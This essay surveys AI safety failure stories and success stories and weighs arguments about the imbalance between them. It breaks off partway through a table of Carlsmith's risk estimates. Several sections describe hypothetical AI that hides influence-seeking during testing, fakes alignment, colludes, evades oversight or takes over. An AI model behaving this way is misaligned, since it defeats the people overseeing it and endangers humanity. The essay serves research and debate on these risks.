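# Why AI safety writing describes failure far more often than success

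## What are failure stories and success stories in AI safety?

AI safety is research that tries to prevent artificial intelligence from causing serious harm. It covers faults in present systems, such as a chatbot producing threats against its user, and the possibility that future systems will escape human control. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), an international list of what researchers should work on, divides the subject into assessing risks, building trustworthy systems and keeping them under control.

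Much AI safety writing consists of stories about the future. A failure story describes how the development of advanced AI leads to serious harm. A success story describes how people avoid the serious dangers of advanced AI, including the steps they take to do so. A common complaint is that the field has produced many failure stories and few success stories. People disagree about whether that is true, why it might be, and whether it matters, partly because they often mean different things by "success".

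Almost all of these stories involve alignment, which means making an AI system pursue what its developers or users intend. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review that over 100 experts helped to prepare, defines alignment more broadly, so that the intentions, values or norms may be those of a whole society. It also describes two ways alignment can fail. A developer may specify a goal that only roughly matches the real one. In one experiment, training on human feedback made systems better at convincing evaluators that their answers were right, but no better at getting them right. A system may also learn the wrong lesson from good examples. Researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same spot, and when they moved the coin, the agent went past it to the old spot.

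The other idea is existential risk, a risk of human extinction or of the permanent loss of most of humanity's potential. Alignment Forum's *Existential risk* traces the term to a 2002 paper by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Extinction is the standard example, as the philosopher Adam Bales notes, but the definition also covers a world where people survive under permanent tyranny, so a failure story need not end with everyone dead. Bengio and colleagues report that some experts find extinction through loss of control plausible, while others think that AI systems will never have the necessary capabilities or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time.

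### A failure story in two parts

In March 2019, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano published *What failure looks like*, which later writers have often linked to. He wanted to replace the stock image of a malicious machine that surprises its makers and quickly overpowers everyone else, which he thought was probably wrong. He conceded that his expectations would be closer to that image if AI progress were fast enough.

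The first part, which he calls "going out with a whimper", is about the difference between goals that are easy to measure and goals that are hard to measure. Someone who wants to persuade Bob to vote for Alice can try many messages and keep whatever works. That method doesn't work for helping Bob decide whether he *should* vote for Alice, because there is no quick way to measure whether he ended up wiser. Machine learning fits programs to data by trial and error on a huge scale, so it makes persuading Bob much easier but is far less useful for helping him think.

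From there, people gradually hand more decisions to systems that optimise measurable stand-ins, such as profit for value to consumers, or reported crime for actual crime. The stand-ins work well enough for a while, but eventually improving them no longer serves the real goals. Companies profit by manipulating customers and capturing regulators, and police forces lower the number of complaints by suppressing them. People notice and repair the measures, which works until the systems become too complicated for human reasoning. The repairs are then also left to automated trial and error, which has its own measurable target. Control is lost at no single moment. People are getting richer, educated opinion is split on whether anything is wrong, and any state that slows down falls behind economically and militarily. In the end, human intentions are only one weak influence among many on where society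 goes.

Christiano's second part, "going out with a bang", is about the influence-seeking behaviour that training might produce. Training searches through a vast number of possible patterns of behaviour and keeps those that score well. Any patterns that aim at gaining influence would score well too, since good performance in training is a good route to influence, and developers couldn't tell them apart from the behaviour they wanted by score alone. Christiano says he doesn't know how often this would happen. He has reason to worry because many different goals would lead a system to seek influence. He finds some reassurance in the fact that training changes systems gradually, so it may arrive at roughly the right behaviour before influence-seeking becomes sophisticated enough to work. Overall, he thinks influence-seeking is very plausible by default, and that it is possible, though less likely,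 that developers would get it almost every time even if they made a concerted effort to avoid it.

If influence-seeking systems survive training, they begin by being useful and looking harmless. Tests for good behaviour then favour systems that look good when tested. Occasionally a system fails openly (for example, an automated company steals the money it handles), and people come to understand the danger in general terms. But if people are good at stopping small failures, they may never get a medium-sized warning. Meanwhile, society grows so dependent on automated systems that it could not recover if many of them failed together. Then a war, a natural disaster or a cyberattack causes a few systems to fail, their failures cause others, and the influence-seeking systems no longer have any reason to keep cooperating. Christiano also describes a variant with no visible disaster, in which military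 leaders issue an order and find that it is ignored.

The two parts differ in what goes wrong, and the distinction has lasted. Bengio and colleagues separate "active" loss of control, in which AI systems undermine oversight, from "passive" loss of control, in which people come to rely on AI so heavily that they gradually lose control. Christiano's whimper is closest to the passive kind, and his bang is a clear case of the active kind.

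Christiano did not mean any of this as a prediction. Near the end he wrote, "Any precise vision for catastrophe will necessarily be highly unlikely." Six months later, Asya Bergal interviewed him about why he was relatively hopeful, as part of a project on AI optimism (*Paul Christiano on the safety of future AI systems*, 2019). In a 2021 conversation on the podcast AXRP, he guessed that a failure to align AI makes the future something like 10% or 20% worse in expectation. That is an enormous loss but far from certain doom, and readers who infer an author's forecast from how bleak his scenario is will often get it wrong.

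### What failure stories are for

Some failure stories are meant to help readers picture a danger. Holden Karnofsky tells a couple in Cold Takes' *How we could stumble into AI catastrophe*, and says the piece is more about "visualizing possibilities" than providing arguments. Researchers want a stricter kind of failure story, called a threat model, which lays out a causal path so that they can look for points at which to intervene.

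Rohin Shah, in *The Importance of Threat Models for AI Alignment*, divides a threat model into a development model of how people come to build very powerful AI and a risk model of how that AI leads to catastrophe. The old worry about a machine that single-mindedly maximises some quantity has a risk model (the machine will seek power and resources) and suggests remedies, such as having it maximise less hard, but nobody could say how likely developers were to build such a machine. Language models lacked a clear risk model. It was easy to see how developers might get from them to powerful AI, but hard to say what would go wrong or what to do about it. Shah proposes a threat model with both parts. Developers train neural networks on varied tasks until the networks acquire general skills. Then the world changes, for instance through a pandemic, and a system adapts competently but no longer does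 what anyone wants. This threat model suggests remedies, such as searching for cases of bad generalisation during training or building systems that fall back on a safe policy in unfamiliar conditions.

DeepMind's *Clarifying AI X-risk* (2022) sorted existing threat models by technical cause and by the path from that cause to catastrophe, which exposed combinations nobody had worked out. The company's safety researchers then asked which story they would find most likely if a catastrophe from misaligned AI had occurred. They chose one in which developers scale up existing methods, a system acquires an unintended goal and seeks power, its deceptive behaviour keeps developers from noticing, and important people fail to respond to early warnings. The researchers explicitly left the probability of such a catastrophe out of the exercise.

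AI companies put threat models to a more practical use. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one developer's safety framework, in which staff lay out the causal pathway to a catastrophe and test whether their model supplies a step that nothing else could. If it doesn't, the developer concludes that the barrier at that step remains. This conclusion is reliable only if the pathways are described well, and good descriptions are scarce despite the many failure stories in the literature. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) notes a lack of concrete, step-by-step accounts of how present systems could come to pose a catastrophic threat, and Bengio and colleagues list the lack of detailed threat modelling among the evidence gaps on loss of control.

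### Wei Dai's five success stories

LessWrong, the forum where much of this writing appears, has a page on success stories called *AI Success Models*. The page defines these models as proposed paths to a win through aligned AI, contrasts them with threat models, and notes that they are high-level sketches so far. It lists Wei Dai's *AI Safety "Success Stories"* (2019). Wei Dai had noticed that researchers who all said they wanted "safe" AI were picturing quite different futures, so he collected and named the ones he had heard over the years.

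- **Sovereign Singleton.** An autonomous system of superhuman intelligence takes over the world and runs it according to some specification of human values.
- **Pivotal Tool.** People use a powerful but limited system to perform one decisive act, after which it stops and waits for instructions. Shutting down every rival AI project is an example from the discussion under the post.
- **Corrigible Contender.** Systems with no long-term aims of their own act on the short-term preferences of the people they serve, and hold their ground against competing systems, including unaligned ones.
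- **Interim Quality-of-Life Improver.** The major powers agree to limit AI development. Relatively safe, limited systems cure diseases and solve pressing technical problems while researchers take their time over the hard part. Wei Dai credits this one to Rohin Shah.
- **Research Assistant.** A project with a small lead builds AI that helps with its research, and so turns the small lead into a larger one.

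He then rated the five on a number of dimensions. Three of them show what each story demands.

| Success story | Difficulty of the safety problems | Capability lead needed over competitors | Assumes strong global coordination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sovereign Singleton | Very high | High | No |
| Pivotal Tool | Medium | High | No |
| Corrigible Contender | High | None | No |
| Interim Quality-of-Life Improver | Low | None | Yes |
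| Research Assistant | Low | Low | No |

The ratings are partly Wei Dai's own estimates, and he invited people to dispute them. The Interim Quality-of-Life Improver has easy technical problems and needs no lead over anyone, but it requires an agreement among the world's powers. Shah himself was less sure about that requirement, since he could imagine worlds in which safe systems stay competitive and strong coordination is unnecessary. The Corrigible Contender needs neither a lead nor an agreement, but its technical problems are hard because it competes in the open and can't give up any capability for the sake of safety. The Research Assistant looks undemanding in every respect mainly because it is unfinished. Wei Dai describes it as paving the way to one of the more definitive stories.

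Wei Dai wrote that a list like this makes researchers' aims explicit and lets others compare them. A commenter who summarised the post for a newsletter thought it brought people closer to asking of any given approach, "Where exactly does this help us?" Another commenter doubted that the field was ready for that question, since most technical work at such an early stage could contribute to most of the stories. Wei Dai partly agreed, but replied that some research makes sense mainly within one story. He gave the example of designing safe question-answering systems, which belongs to the Pivotal Tool story.

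Other writers have since tried to describe success more fully. *What success looks like*, a 2022 post titled in reply to Christiano's, describes six scenarios. Writers on strategy use "theory of victory" to mean a secure end state together with a plausible strategy for reaching it.

### Three meanings of success

In some AI safety writing, success means that a technical method works and developers can build a powerful system that does what they intend. In other texts, it means that the world gets through the arrival of advanced AI without a catastrophe, or that the world afterwards is a good one. A description of that good world is a positive vision, whether or not it includes the steps that lead there.

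A text can describe any of these without the others. The LessWrong list includes an overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI, which is success in the technical sense. In *Any further work on AI Safety Success Stories?*, a forum user named Krieger complained of seeing many frameworks for technical proposals but hardly anything on the pathways by which civilisation would survive. Krieger put Wei Dai's post largely in the technical group too, because it mostly describes the form the AI takes. That seems a little harsh, since the post also has columns on leads and coordination, but writing about those pathways is indeed scarce. A technical success could still be followed by catastrophe. When a commenter suggested that the world would be safer once a Pivotal Tool had disabled all rival projects, Wei Dai pointed out that someone would then own an extremely powerful machine that obeys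 orders, that many people and governments would want it, and that the owner's unilateral act would have upset world politics.

The world can also avoid catastrophe without anyone having shown that alignment methods are reliable. Karnofsky's *Success without dignity*, another entry on the LessWrong list, describes such a case in what its subtitle calls a story of "avoiding catastrophe by luck".

Positive visions often leave out both the method for reaching a good outcome and the transition to it. *Positive Alignment* (2026) starts from an AI agent that obeys instructions and does no observable harm, and argues that we should aim for more, just as public health must promote health as well as prevent disease. *Optimising for Flourishing* (2026) assumes advanced AI and near-abundance, and proposes judging AI systems by human and planetary flourishing. These papers are useful to people deciding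 what to build towards, but they give little help to someone who wants to know how the world avoids Christiano's "whimper", in which people lose control while prospering on most of the usual measures.

The most ambitious recent success story, *AI 2040*, tries to describe the whole path from the present to a good outcome. Published in July 2026 by AI Futures Project, a small forecasting nonprofit, it is a recommendation rather than a prediction. In it, the American and Chinese governments act to delay superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) from 2030 to 2040. Rodriguez and Cox summarise the steps as a verified deal between the two countries, then a cautious decade in which people solve alignment, spread the technology's power widely and keep the process reversible. Co-author Daniel Kokotajlo told Axios' *First look* (2026) that the delay gives society more time to prepare and to solve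 the problems that superintelligence brings. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) calls the scenario a "positive vision", but it is a success story by the definitions used here because most of it concerns how to reach the good outcome.

The same group's earlier scenario, AI 2027, is harder to classify. AI Futures Project's *Our first project* describes one of its two branches as ending in AI takeover and the other in "utopia (sort of)". Rodriguez and Cox, looking back and evidently describing the same two branches, say that AI 2027 ended in human extinction or in an irreversible concentration of power. Humanity survives the arrival of superintelligence in the second branch, so readers who ask only about catastrophe in the narrow sense would count it as a success, while those who think permanent rule by a few people destroys most of the future's potential value would count it as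 a failure.

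## How large is the imbalance, and where does it run the other way?

Nobody seems to have measured the imbalance directly. Most people who complain about it are relying on their own reading, as Krieger was. The closest thing to a count comes from LessWrong, where users tag posts, and posts under failure tags outnumber posts under success tags by between two and three to one. That ratio is probably smaller than one would expect from the complaints, and it varies a lot depending on what counts as success.

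### Counting posts on LessWrong

On 22 August 2026, LessWrong listed 121 posts under its tag for threat models and 47 under its tag for success models. These are the natural tags to compare, but a few others cover related topics.

| Tag | Posts on 22 August 2026 |
|---|---|
| Threat Models (AI) | 121 |
| AI Risk Concrete Stories | 53 |
| AI Success Models | 47 |
| Aligned AI Proposals | 178 |
| Utopia | 36 |

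Adding the concrete stories to the threat models brings the ratio to almost four to one, though the true figure is a little lower because some posts carry both tags. If proposals for building aligned AI also count as success, the imbalance reverses, with up to 174 posts about failure and up to 225 about success. Most of these proposals probably shouldn't count for people who ask for success stories, since those people usually want to know how the world safely reaches a future with advanced AI, and a training method doesn't explain that. Still, the numbers are hard to reconcile with the cruder complaint that the field writes about problems and never about solutions.

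Tags are a weak measure, though, because users apply them by hand and unevenly. LessWrong's *Threat Models (AI)* page includes posts on whether a prion disease in deer will spread to humans and on why people should care about free software. The *AI Risk Concrete Stories* page includes a news item about Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, and lists at least four instalments of a single series separately. One post appears under both threat models and success models. The totals are also unreliable, since a copy of the threat-model page from September 2026 shows only about 100 posts.

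In October 2025, 19 of the 33 LessWrong posts under the success tag dated from 2022, the year after the last edit to the tag's description. Interest in success stories may have peaked that year, or a few enthusiastic users may have labelled posts and then stopped, in which case later success stories may lack the label. LessWrong showed 32 posts under the tag in November 2025 and 47 the following August, while the concrete failure stories went from 45 to 53 over about the same period. These counts aren't good evidence that the gap is narrowing, because the August figures come from a list that seems to overcount.

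Counting posts by tag also gives every post equal weight. The threat-model page includes the researcher Ajeya Cotra's argument that the easiest path to very powerful AI probably leads to AI takeover, which has an estimated reading time of 75 minutes. The success page includes Krieger's question, which takes one minute to read. An estimate of how much work has gone into each kind of story would have to weight these posts differently.

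Readers' votes are tilted further toward failure than the posts themselves. The highest-scoring success post in the October 2025 list, the overview of 11 proposals for building safe AI, had 211 points. Ten posts on the threat-model page score higher. The top one, with 1,045, is "AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities" by Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early and very pessimistic writer on AI risk. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do whatever people can.) Votes partly reflect how good a post is and how well known its author is, so they don't show that readers prefer to read about failure. But someone who mostly reads popular posts will think the imbalance is larger than it is, which may explain some of the complaints.

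### What studies of the texts found

Two academic studies have read AI risk texts closely, and both bear on the question, although neither set out to compare failure with success.

*The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) compares one text from each of three camps. *The Problem*, by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that warns of human extinction from AI, represents people worried about existential risk. *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, by the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, represents accelerationists, who want to develop AI as fast as possible. The research philosophy of the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR) represents scholars who concentrate on present harms, such as surveillance and racial bias. The paper examines what the future society looks like according to each text, who wins and who loses, whether AI continues earlier technology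 or breaks with it, and whether people can still change the outcome.

Andreessen wants a future of growing intelligence, energy and abundance, perhaps reaching other stars. DAIR wants technology that is accountable to marginalised communities, who can refuse a harmful system even when engineers are able to build it. In MIRI's text, the goals are safety and survival, which people must secure before a better future can come. Of the three, the AI safety text has the least developed positive vision, which is consistent with the complaint.

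MIRI also calls for international coordination and an "off switch" for AI development, which is at least the beginning of a success story by the definitions used here. Oldenburg and Papyshev argue that all three texts present the future as more or less fixed unless people adopt the author's remedy. If they are right, MIRI's text offers only one way out, and it is drastic.

One text per camp can't support much of a generalisation, and Oldenburg and Papyshev call their analysis a snapshot. They picked MIRI for its size and standing among organisations concerned with existential risk, but it is also one of the gloomiest. The comparison might have looked quite different if they had chosen Christiano or Karnofsky to represent the same camp.

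Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026), in *AI going rogue?*, examined a larger sample of 81 peer-reviewed papers on AI and existential risk. They searched the academic databases Scopus and Web of Science in September 2024, found 233 items, and removed duplicates and anything off the subject. At least two of the three researchers read each paper, using a coding sheet to record how it defined AI, how it handled time and probability, and what it assumed about the surrounding world.

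Bareis and colleagues found that almost none of the papers discussed the conditions that advanced AI depends on, such as chips, investment, politics and who owns the infrastructure. Many took growing capabilities for granted and went on to estimate the probability or date of a disaster. Bareis and colleagues think this omission makes the disasters less plausible, and they want regulators to pay more attention to present harms. Whether or not they are right, a failure story without chips, companies or governments offers few points at which to intervene, so many of these papers would make poor threat models. Researchers may therefore lack writing about failure that they can use, even if there is plenty of it overall.

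The study can't show how rare success stories are, however. It didn't count positive visions, and its search terms, such as "existential risk", "catastrophic risk" and "human extinction", were bound to turn up papers about disaster. The databases it used also exclude blogs and forums, where much of the debate takes place. Despite those search terms, the sample includes some constructive work. The study describes one paper that argues that AI agents built on language models could lower the risk of catastrophe, and another that proposes human rights as a basis for long-term AI safety.

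Larger studies of writing about AI tend to look at the public debate, which is more mixed than AI safety writing. *Method, Mind, and Morality* (Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans, 2026) describes earlier work by Fast and Horvitz on 30 years of coverage in *The New York Times*, which found growing concern about losing control of AI alongside hope for benefits in areas such as healthcare.

### When the task is to describe risks

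Some texts are mostly about failure because they were set up to cover risks. Governments at the 2023 Bletchley Park summit called for what became the International AI Safety Report, which summarises the evidence on what general-purpose AI can do, what risks it poses and how people can manage them. It doesn't recommend particular policies, so it could hardly contain a success story like *AI 2040*, which is a policy recommendation throughout. The MIT AI Risk Repository is a database of risks gathered from existing lists and classifications, so its entries shouldn't be counted as evidence of pessimism.

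The same is true of some of the field's reference works. The *Threat Model Literature Review*, a companion to DeepMind's *Clarifying AI X-risk*, assesses each threat model by how much it helps people generate and prioritise alignment research. Accounts of things going well were outside its scope.

But governments could still commission a lopsided set of documents, even if each one does its job properly. Perhaps they should also ask for a review of possible routes through the arrival of advanced AI, with the evidence for and against each. The Singapore Consensus is a step in that direction because it lists research that would make AI safer, but it leaves open how the world would use the results. So the official documents reveal little about their writers' temperament, though they may reveal something about what governments think to ask for.

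### Where the tilt runs the other way

Machine learning, the wider field to which technical AI safety belongs, has had the opposite problem. For *The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research* (also part of Birhane's 2022 thesis, *Automating Ambiguity*), Abeba Birhane and colleagues studied the values behind 100 of the most highly cited papers from two leading conferences, NeurIPS and ICML, in 2008, 2009, 2018 and 2019. They chose highly cited papers because these both reflect and shape what the community values. After annotating more than 3,500 sentences, they found that very few of the papers discussed possible negative impacts at all.

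*Metaethical Perspectives on 'Benchmarking' AI Ethics* (2022) reports that performance was the most common value, appearing in 87% of the papers. Two annotators worked on 40% of the papers, and their agreement on values was 0.61 on Cohen's kappa, which is respectable for a subject so hard to define. Kappa corrects for agreement by chance and reaches 1 when annotators always agree.

Even the newest of these papers came out about three years before ChatGPT. Conferences have since encouraged or required authors to add statements about the broader impact of their work. The effect seems to have been modest at first. *Metaethical Perspectives on 'Benchmarking' AI Ethics* cites research from 2021 in which such statements often avoided negative consequences or stayed vague. Authors may well be more forthcoming today, but Birhane's sample is too old to show whether they are, and it would be a mistake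 to quote it as a description of machine learning in 2026.

Machine learning papers also report success more often than failure, though in a narrower sense. *Position: Embracing Negative Results in Machine Learning* (2024) criticizes the field for publishing almost nothing but positive results, typically experiments in which a new method beats the old ones. Ideas that sounded good but didn't work tend to go unpublished.

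Alignment papers that propose methods probably share the wider field's habit of publishing what works, although nobody appears to have counted. Papers on reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers, reported that it made models more helpful. Other researchers then reported its faults, including an experiment in which systems became more convincing without being right more often. The papers proposing methods report success only in the technical sense, which may be why people looking for success stories overlook them.

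People who run AI companies often describe positive futures. *Tracing the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine* (2025), an analysis of texts by AI executives, found that belief in an almost utopian future was among their most common themes. One text includes a promise of "shared prosperity to an unimaginable degree". Executives have an obvious interest in making such promises, though some, such as Anthropic's Dario Amodei, have also written about the dangers. A promise of prosperity is a success story only if it includes an account of how people avoid those dangers.

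People working in AI safety sometimes report good news too. In March 2026 Boaz Barak, a computer scientist who does alignment research and teaches a course on AI safety, summarized his intuitions in *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs*. He wrote that as models became more capable, they had also become better aligned on several measures, including how well they follow the specifications that developers write for them. He was most encouraged that alignment had kept improving even after models arguably outgrew reliable human supervision. He connected this with the fact that there had so far been no very significant scheming or collusion between models, which meant that developers could use models to monitor other models.

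He had serious reservations. He said alignment had improved more slowly than the stakes had risen, and models were still vulnerable to deliberate attacks, prone to exploiting flaws in how developers score them, and sometimes dishonest. He warned that if models began to scheme, developers would find it hard even to measure their alignment, because models already have a good deal of situational awareness. In his view, the worst news was that society wasn't ready for AI and showed no signs of getting ready.

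*The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* is a status report, but it also sketches the technical half of a success story. Barak doesn't expect a single clever idea to solve alignment. He wants researchers to run many rounds of experiments to find ways of using more computing power to make AI systems more honest and better monitored. He offers much less on the social half. He considers a pause in AI development impractical and isn't confident that governments would use the time wisely.

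### How to measure it properly

On this evidence, the imbalance holds mainly for scenarios and strategic arguments by people worried about existential risk, especially popular ones. Official risk documents share it by design. Technical alignment papers probably don't, and machine-learning papers and executives' essays lean the other way. But most of this rests on tags, small samples and inference. A content analysis of AI safety writing would provide stronger evidence, but no such study has come to light. Anthis and colleagues note that even for AI in general, there is still little large-scale research on public discourse.

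The result would depend most on which texts researchers sampled. They would have to choose texts by where they appeared and who wrote them, because searching for words like "extinction" would select for failure stories. LessWrong had about 20,000 posts under its general AI tag in August 2026, so they could start with a random sample of a few hundred and add papers, company publications and government reports. Each genre would need its own figure, because a single ratio would mostly reflect the mix of posts and official reports the researchers happened to include.

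Coders would then note whether each text contains a failure story, a success story, a positive vision or a technical result, or several of these. They would also record the text's purpose and how detailed each part is, so that one hopeful paragraph at the end doesn't count as much as fifty pages about catastrophe. At least two people should code each text independently, and the 0.61 in Birhane's study gives some idea of the agreement to expect. Citations or votes would separately show which texts readers see most.

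Software could extend the hand coding to far more texts. *Automatic Detection of Research Values from Scientific Abstracts Across Computer Science Subfields* (2025) used software to identify the values that researchers express in their abstracts. Anthis and colleagues combined computer analysis of millions of newspaper articles and social media posts with interviews of 57 AI professionals. Interviews would be especially useful because a text can't show whether its author had a success story in mind and left it out.

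The study would also need to compare AI safety writing with writing in other fields that deal with disasters. If people who write about pandemics or nuclear war produce three failure stories for every success story, then the same ratio in AI safety needs no explanation specific to AI.

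## Does safety require describing every way to fail but only one way to succeed?

According to one defence of the imbalance, which this report calls the coverage argument, the arrival of advanced AI is safe only if nothing goes badly wrong, whichever path events take. A single path to disaster would make it unsafe, so anyone who wants to show that it is safe has to think about all the paths. Success requires only one good path. A field that did its job well would therefore produce many failure stories, each about a different danger, and far fewer success stories.

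Much safety research is already divided by the kind of failure it tries to prevent. Researchers who study the inner workings of AI models are guarding against systems whose reasoning nobody can follow. Security specialists are guarding against thieves who copy a model, and regulators against companies that release a dangerous one. None of these efforts can replace the others. Understanding how a model works, for example, doesn't stop a thief from copying it.

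Some writing explicitly aims to cover the ways AI could go wrong. *AI x-risk, approximately ordered by embarrassment* lists scenarios "that we must avoid", ranked by how embarrassing it would be to let each one happen. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) applies failure-mode analysis, an engineering method, to human extinction. It has about sixty pages on what could go wrong and why, followed by a chapter on prevention that begins on page 65 and one on coexistence between people and AI that begins on page 70.

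### Ten ways to fail

Suppose that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe in ten ways, that each has a 5% chance of happening, and that the ten are independent, so that one happening makes no difference to the chance of another. People escape catastrophe only if they escape all ten. The chance of escaping any one is 0.95, so the total risk is

1 − 0.95^10 ≈ 0.40

or about 40%. Somebody who studied one of these dangers and correctly found it unlikely could still badly underestimate the total. The result changes a good deal with the assumptions, though.

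| Situation | Total risk |
|---|---|
| Ten independent failures at 5% each | 40% |
| One failure removed completely | 37% |
| Five failures removed completely | 23% |
| All ten failures halved to 2.5% | 22% |
| All ten failures always occur together | 5% |
| One failure removed, but another doubled to 10% | 40% |

Removing one failure completely helps little, because the other nine remain. This part of the example supports the coverage argument, since a field that put all its effort into one danger would leave most of the risk in place.

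However, halving the risk of all ten failures does as much good as removing five of them, and a measure that halves them all may not need ten descriptions. Slower development, for example, would give people more time to notice any kind of trouble, including kinds nobody has written about. People who favour such a measure still need a varied list of failures to check whether it works against all of them. But the arithmetic shows only that we need a remedy that covers every failure, not that we need a description of each one.

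The example also assumes that the ten failures are independent, which is unlikely. If they all have the same cause, they happen together or not at all, and the ten stories describe a single 5% danger. Many real failure stories share ingredients, such as a very capable system, a goal that nobody intended and weak oversight. In the discussion of *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk*, one participant similarly objected to rating the strength of each argument separately because the arguments aren't independent.

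### When failures and remedies interact

Correlation lowers the risk in the ten-failure example, but it raises the risk when people rely on several layers of protection, because a disaster then happens only if every layer fails. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, imagine ten safety techniques that each fail 10% of the time. If the failures are independent, the chance that all ten fail is one in ten billion. If all ten fail under exactly the same conditions, the chance is still 10%, so nine of the techniques add no protection.

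Dung and Mai compared seven alignment techniques with seven general conditions that might defeat them. The conditions include a sudden jump in capabilities, collusion between AI systems, and systems that pretend to be aligned during training. Training on human feedback, training on AI feedback, and using a weaker supervisor to train a stronger system are all easy for developers to adopt, but they share almost all their weaknesses. Dung and Mai say this is because all three rely on the same standard way of building language models. One of the conditions, dangerous generalisation from alignment training, could defeat every technique except Scientist AI, a proposed system that explains and predicts but doesn't pursue goals.

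Dung and Mai also found that combining AI debate with representation engineering is more promising. In AI debate, two systems argue opposite sides of a question before a human judge, which could expose a system that only pretends to be aligned. Representation engineering alters a model's internal representations of concepts such as honesty. The two techniques have largely different weaknesses, so together they might cover most of the seven conditions. However, dangerous generalisation could cause both to fail, and nobody yet knows whether they are compatible in practice. Dung and Mai call their analysis exploratory. It rests on their reading of the literature rather than experiments, and a different choice of conditions could have shown more or less overlap.

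Still, it's a good argument for studying failure, and a better one than the number of possible disasters. A plan that relies on several layers may be very safe or barely safe, depending on whether the layers fail together, and nobody can tell which without examining how each one fails. The analysis also shows that just seven conditions can account for a great many separate stories of failure.

Any list of separate catastrophes leaves out some dangers. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) contrasts "decisive" risks, such as an open takeover by a superintelligent system, with "accumulative" ones, in which smaller harms gradually weaken economic and political structures until a triggering event causes an irreversible collapse. None of these harms would be an existential catastrophe by itself. Writers have to choose which combinations to describe, because even ten harms make 45 pairs and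 120 groups of three.

Barak, whose report on the state of AI safety was fairly hopeful, described ways AI could go badly in *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (July 2026). He covers misuse of AI for cyberattacks or weapons, loss of control, concentration of power, and a shift in world power towards authoritarian states. He adds a fifth category, the "hot mess", in which many problems combine and no single cause explains the result. He guesses that if AI turns out badly, it will be in this way.

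He considers several scenarios because a remedy for one can make another worse. Governments could reduce misuse by allowing only trusted parties to use the most capable models, but those parties would then have a great advantage over everyone else. Wide access spreads power more evenly but also gives more people the means to do harm. The last row of the table above shows a simple version of this problem, in which removing one danger doubles another and the total risk doesn't fall.

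Barak gives an example of how a hot mess might develop. Job losses turn the public against AI, data centre construction slows, and companies reserve scarce computing power for their richest clients. Then terrorists use AI in an attack that does significant but not catastrophic damage. The American government panics and restricts all new models to the companies' own researchers and the national security agencies. China begins its own secret programme, and eventually one side believes it has a temporary lead and considers striking first. The restriction on new models is a safety measure, and someone who had read only about misuse might well have recommended it.

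### Is survival the narrow target?

The coverage argument so far is only that there are several dangers to watch. In *AGI ruin scenarios are likely (and disjunctive)*, Nate Soares (2022) makes the much stronger claim that ruin is disjunctive, meaning any one of several events is enough to cause it, while survival is conjunctive, meaning several events all have to happen. He wrote the post because people kept asking how he could be so confident that humanity would hit the small target of catastrophe, and he replied that survival is the small target. He put the chance of ruin from misaligned AI within our lifetimes above 90%.

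His model has three groups of things that need to go right. In the wider world, there must be a way to use early AGI to stop others from destroying the world, and a leading organisation must know of it, accept it, and have enough time. On the technical side, researchers must see every lethal problem early enough to solve it, and do much of the work before they have an AGI to study. Inside the organisation, managers must tell real solutions from fake ones under great pressure, staff must recognise warning signs, and nobody may leak the technology.

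Multiplying the probabilities of meeting each requirement gives the chance of survival only if the requirements are independent. Three independent requirements at 50% each would give a 12.5% chance, and each further requirement would lower it. If a world that meets one requirement usually meets the others, the chance is close to 50%. Soares himself raises this objection to multiplying and accepts it. The requirements all depend on how competent humanity is, so however many problems he lists, his estimate of survival can't fall below the chance that he is wrong about humanity's competence.

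He thinks that chance is small, and his main evidence is the American response to COVID-19. By his account, the federal government banned private testing and confiscated protective equipment that states had bought. So the length of his list matters less than it seems to. A reader could accept every requirement on it and still reject the 90% by expecting people to handle AI better than they handled the pandemic.

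Several readers pointed out omissions in the model. A commenter called titotal objected that it relies on an unstated premise, that an early rogue AI would defeat humanity. Rob Bensinger, who had helped edit the post, answered that human scientific ability is poor compared with what is possible. He cited AlphaGo Zero, a system that taught itself the board game Go and surpassed 2,500 years of human study in about 72 hours. That is a reason to believe the premise, though a struggle for control of the world would not be confined to a board. Another commenter said that the model omits slow progress and early accidents that shock people into action. Soares had already dismissed the idea that accidents would have this effect as wishful thinking, again because of the pandemic.

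MIRI's *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin*, from 2023, supports Soares by claiming there are "many paths leading to disaster for every path leading to utopia". Counting paths doesn't establish much by itself. There are countless places to drop one's keys on the way home and only one pocket to keep them in, yet most people arrive with their keys. The claim also leaves out worlds that avoid disaster without being utopias.

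MIRI also offers an argument about how likely the paths are. A plan picked at random from all those that would achieve some extremely difficult technological goal would probably include gathering resources and removing threats, because those steps help with almost any ambitious goal, and people are both a resource and a threat. Human plans are usually less dangerous because human brains contain a lot of machinery that rules out the worst ones. MIRI expects current training methods to produce systems whose plans resemble the random plan more than a human one. If that's right, survival is the narrow target, because training would normally produce systems with dangerous plans.

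Barak observes that present models show no significant scheming, which is evidence for the opposite view. He says that when a model fails at a task, the failure usually has something to do with the task, as when the model ignores an obvious limit. He admits that this could change as models become more capable. His observation is still the right kind of evidence, because the dispute is about what training tends to produce rather than how many disasters people can describe.

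### Catastrophe as a chain

A well-known report on AI risk, *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021), has the reverse structure, in which catastrophe requires six steps to all happen by 2070. Carlsmith gives each step a probability, assuming the earlier ones have happened.

| Step | Carlsmith's estimate in 2021 |
|---|---|
| People can afford to build AI systems that plan, understand power and outperform the best humans at important tasks | 65% |
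| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% |
| Systems that wouldn't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that would but still look attractive to deploy | 40% |
| Some deployed systems seek power and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
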